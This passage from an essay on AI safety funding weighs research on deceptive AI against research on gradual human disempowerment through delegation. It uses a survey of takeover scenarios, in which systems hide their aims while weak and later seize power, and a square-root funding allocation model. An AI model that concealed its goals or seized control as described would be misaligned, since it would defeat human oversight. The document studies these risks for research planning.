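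The best available figures on how researchers divide the danger are old. In a 2021 survey by Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett, leading researchers in AI safety and governance were to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. They then divided the probability among possible causes. These are the average answers:

| Cause | Share of the probability |
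|---|---|
| One system suddenly becomes superintelligent and takes control | 16% |
| Systems learn to seek influence, behave well while weak and then seize power | 16% |
| Systems pursue what is easy to measure | 18% |
| War or misuse | 26% |
| Something else | 25% |

Only the third cause clearly needs no deception. If the other two takeover causes both involve concealment, they account for 32 of the 50 percentage points assigned to takeover in the survey, or 64%. But a system that becomes strong enough very quickly may not have to hide. If it hides in only half of such cases, concealment's share falls to 48%. The "something else" category could raise or lower this share, since some respondents used it for variations on the takeover stories.

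*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that people expect the risk to come from rogue AI instead of "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". Another thought the most pressing problem was unethical companies. Because these answers were selected, they show that some experts hold such views but not how many. A new survey could ask how much of the danger would remain if AI systems never concealed anything.

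### What researchers on gradual disempowerment recommend

Kulveit and colleagues make four groups of recommendations, and other researchers have taken up the one on measurement most.

| Recommendation | Examples | What has followed |
|---|---|---|
| Measure human influence | Track AI's share of GDP, unsupervised spending by AI and how complex laws have become | Benchmarks and formal models, mostly of single conversations or institutions |
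| Limit AI's influence | Require human oversight, restrict what AI may own and tax AI revenues | Some oversight law and many designs for agents' permissions |
| Strengthen human influence | Build AI delegates that bargain for people, and make democratic processes faster | Mainly proposals |
| Align whole societies | Work out how institutions made up of people and AI can keep serving people | Early theory |

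The measures have become more exact. Oberman, for example, defines disempowerment as what a person could have achieved alone, judged by their original goals, minus what they can expect to achieve with an AI adviser. No comparable measure exists for a country, partly because nobody can observe what its people would have achieved without AI.

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because a limit that sacrifices more value gives people more to gain by evading it. They also warn that fixing one institution can weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, those people become dependent on the government. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want research on whole societies, but they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

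Later papers mostly develop the theory. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a loop in which human deliberation looks slow and expensive, so institutions delegate more, and people become less able to contest the results. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) examines how humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. That question is useful for the ministry, which doesn't need to control every step in a tender as long as it gets good roads and can reverse its decisions.

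*Gradual disempowerment concrete research projects*, by one of Kulveit's co-authors, lists more practical work, including indicators of lost influence, historical comparisons, simulations of large groups of AI agents, and AI that complements people instead of replacing them. Of the projects the author is not pursuing, they most want someone to develop the indicators. They think a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours. They promised to comment on the first ten one-page plans they were sent, and had received seven by the last update.

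A commenter doubted that AI designed to complement people would help much, since full automation would probably follow anyway. The author replied that the period when people and AI together outperform AI alone is worth extending because it is a crucial time to do useful work. This is reasonable, but it is a stronger argument for extending that period than for any particular way of using it.

### An illustrative allocation model

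Suppose a funder divides a budget between research on deception, which gets a share x, and research on open delegation, which gets the rest. Let p be the probability that the danger involves concealment. Suppose also that the benefit of research grows with the square root of the effort, so four times the money does twice as much good. The funder wants to maximise:

A√x + B√(1 − x)

Here A is how valuable deception research is across both scenarios, and B is the same for research on delegation. At the best split, an extra pound does equally much good in either place, which means that A/√x equals B/√(1 − x). Squaring both sides and solving for x gives:

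x = A² / (A² + B²)

If each kind of research helps only in its own scenario, its share of the money should be proportional to the square of that scenario's probability. Deception research should then get half the money if the deception scenario has a probability of 0.5, and 84% if it has a probability of 0.7, since 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) is about 0.84.

The best split also depends on how much research aimed at one scenario helps in the other. If p is 0.5 and deception research is half as useful in the open scenario as in the concealed one, A rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the best share for deception research rises to 69%. But research on delegation may also help against schemers, since a spending cap restricts honest and dishonest systems alike. If delegation research is half as useful in the concealed scenario as in the open one, B is also 0.75, and the best share returns to 50%.

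| Probability of concealment (p) | Best share for deception with no spillover | If only deception research spills over | If both kinds spill over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16% | 46% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 69% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 89% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 99% | 75% |

The table assumes that any spillover is half the full benefit. When both kinds of research spill over this much, deception research should get at most 80% of the money, even if concealment is certain.

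Spillover also makes disagreement about p less important. On the two readings above, the 2021 survey gave a p between 0.48 and 0.64. Across that range, the best share for deception runs from 46% to 76% without spillover, but only from 49% to 59% with spillover in both directions. Researchers might therefore learn more about how to divide effort by testing whether tools for one problem work on the other than by arguing about which scenario is more likely.

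A funder doesn't need to find the exact optimum, because large losses come only from neglecting a subject almost entirely. With p at 0.5 and no spillover, giving deception 84% of the money instead of 50% loses about 7% of the possible benefit, while giving it 99% loses 23%. This result comes partly from the square root, which makes the first money spent on a subject extremely productive. If research on delegation needs a large team before it achieves anything, a token grant could be wasted.

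The model also treats p as fixed, although, as noted earlier, p would probably rise if funders abandoned detectors.

### Three positions

Suppose deception research gets 90% of the money for the two subjects, close to the higher figure from the *Shallow review*. People who accept the argument so far could still disagree about what to do next.

One position is that a substantial share of effort should move from deception research to delegation research, perhaps until the split is even. With p at 0.5 and no spillover, an extra pound does three times as much good in delegation research when deception research has 90% of the effort and delegation research has 10%. Moving to an even split would raise the total benefit by about 12%. But that gain assumes that people are as productive after they move. Most would be beginners for some time, and the deception research they left would slow immediately.

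Another position is to move only new money. The field grows by around 20% a year, according to the *Methodology* page. If all the growth went to delegation, deception's share would fall from 90% to 75% after one year, 63% after two and 52% after three, without anyone losing a grant. But deception research would stop growing just as models are becoming harder to monitor. If delegation and deception split the growth equally, deception's share would still be 73% after three years.

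The last position is that research effort should stay where it is. Its defenders can point out that deception researchers have working experiments, while theories of gradual disempowerment are speculative. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such theories and observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Rapid progress in 2026 makes that assumption easier to accept for the next few years, but it doesn't show that people would fail to respond. Defenders can also use the replies discussed earlier, such as that honesty has to come first.

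In the model without spillover, keeping 90% of research effort on deception is right only if p is at least 0.75. If only deception research spills over, the threshold is about 0.71. If both kinds of research spill over by half, no value of p justifies the 90% share. Someone who wants no change therefore has to believe both that concealment is very likely and that delegation research does little against schemers. The second belief is hard to defend, as the spending cap example shows.

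It seems best to shift new funding toward delegation research before moving existing budgets, while still giving some of the growth to deception research. This would give delegation research enough money to show whether it can produce results, and the shift would be easy to reverse if it can't. A larger shift would make sense if budgets stopped growing or the early projects went unusually well. Some of the money could also come from other areas. Interpretability alone has far more papers, and some of that work is probably less useful than research on deception or delegation.

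### Neglected work, and who could do it

Neglect is a reason to put more effort into a subject only if the work would be useful and somebody can do it. Seven one-page plans suggest that AI safety researchers neglect gradual disempowerment. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have studied institutions for much longer, though usually without asking what happens when machines do most of the work.

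Some AI safety researchers doubt that they are the right people to answer certain policy questions. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) suggests further research for the AI 2040 proposal, including how to design a regulator that industry can't capture and how to help government function under extreme pressure. Larsen says these questions are further outside the team's expertise and invites others to improve on its ideas.

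Suppose safety researchers achieve only half as much per pound on institutions as on deception. With p at 0.5 and no spillover, B falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the best share for deception rises from 50% to 80%. This lower productivity is a reason to hire people with other expertise rather than ignore institutions. The UK programme's grant to economists shows that a safety funder can do this. A procurement official who knows how tenders go wrong would also help a team that tests AI agents.

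Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons deskilling gets so little attention, though they say their explanation rests heavily on their own perception. Companies focus on harms that the law already covers and that make customers uncomfortable. Offensive text is easy to identify, whereas people lose skills over time, and the loss may not show in any single conversation. Researchers need publications, so they choose problems with data and benchmarks. Academics also tend to follow the industry's interests, and companies have little commercial reason to help people use their products less.

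If this is right, waiting for the subject to become popular won't work. Funders could pay for data and benchmarks that make it easier to study, including the yearly follow-up of public bodies suggested earlier.

### Does it count as safety research?

The label matters because it determines who reads a funding application. A study of how quickly officials forget how to run a tender might be too institutional for a technical safety call and too narrow for a governance call. The *Shallow review* defines AI safety as technical work to stop future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects. The ministry's bad roads are an unintended effect, but a plan to retain officials falls outside this definition because it isn't technical work.

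There is good reason to limit what counts as safety research. If every study of students who use chatbots counted, money could move away from severe risks without helping anyone keep control of AI. A reasonable test is whether the results would help an institution notice, limit or reverse harmful delegation. The tender study passes this test, but a study of whether chatbots make school essays duller probably doesn't.

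Some of the most useful work is putting known safety measures into practice. The 2026 Singapore document says that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives to use them. The ministry, for example, can ask engineers to inspect its roads without waiting for new research. Funding this work may do more good than funding either kind of research.

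### If capable AI arrives soon

AI companies may fully automate their research before many studies of institutions finish. That favours deception research in the short term, because a better monitor can help a company within months. It also favours delegation projects that produce something quickly, such as a list of decisions that AI companies could still make without AI.

The case for funding slow studies early is different. AI agents may soon run thousands of experiments on lie detectors in a week, but they can't shorten a study that has to follow an office for five years. To learn how officials' skills change after a ministry adopts AI, researchers have to test the officials before it does. They could analyse the results later, perhaps with much better AI, but they couldn't go back and collect measurements they had missed.

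The same reasoning suggests postponing the most ambitious theory. According to the project list, a full account of how to align a civilisation may have to wait for AI systems that can help write it. That plan relies on those systems being honest and competent, so deception research has to succeed first.

A slower transition would leave more time for all of this. Larsen's team estimates that cutting the computing power for AI research to a tenth would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. A one-year change would then take about six years. The ministry lost the ability to run its own tenders in five years, so six years would be enough only if someone kept officials in practice during that time.
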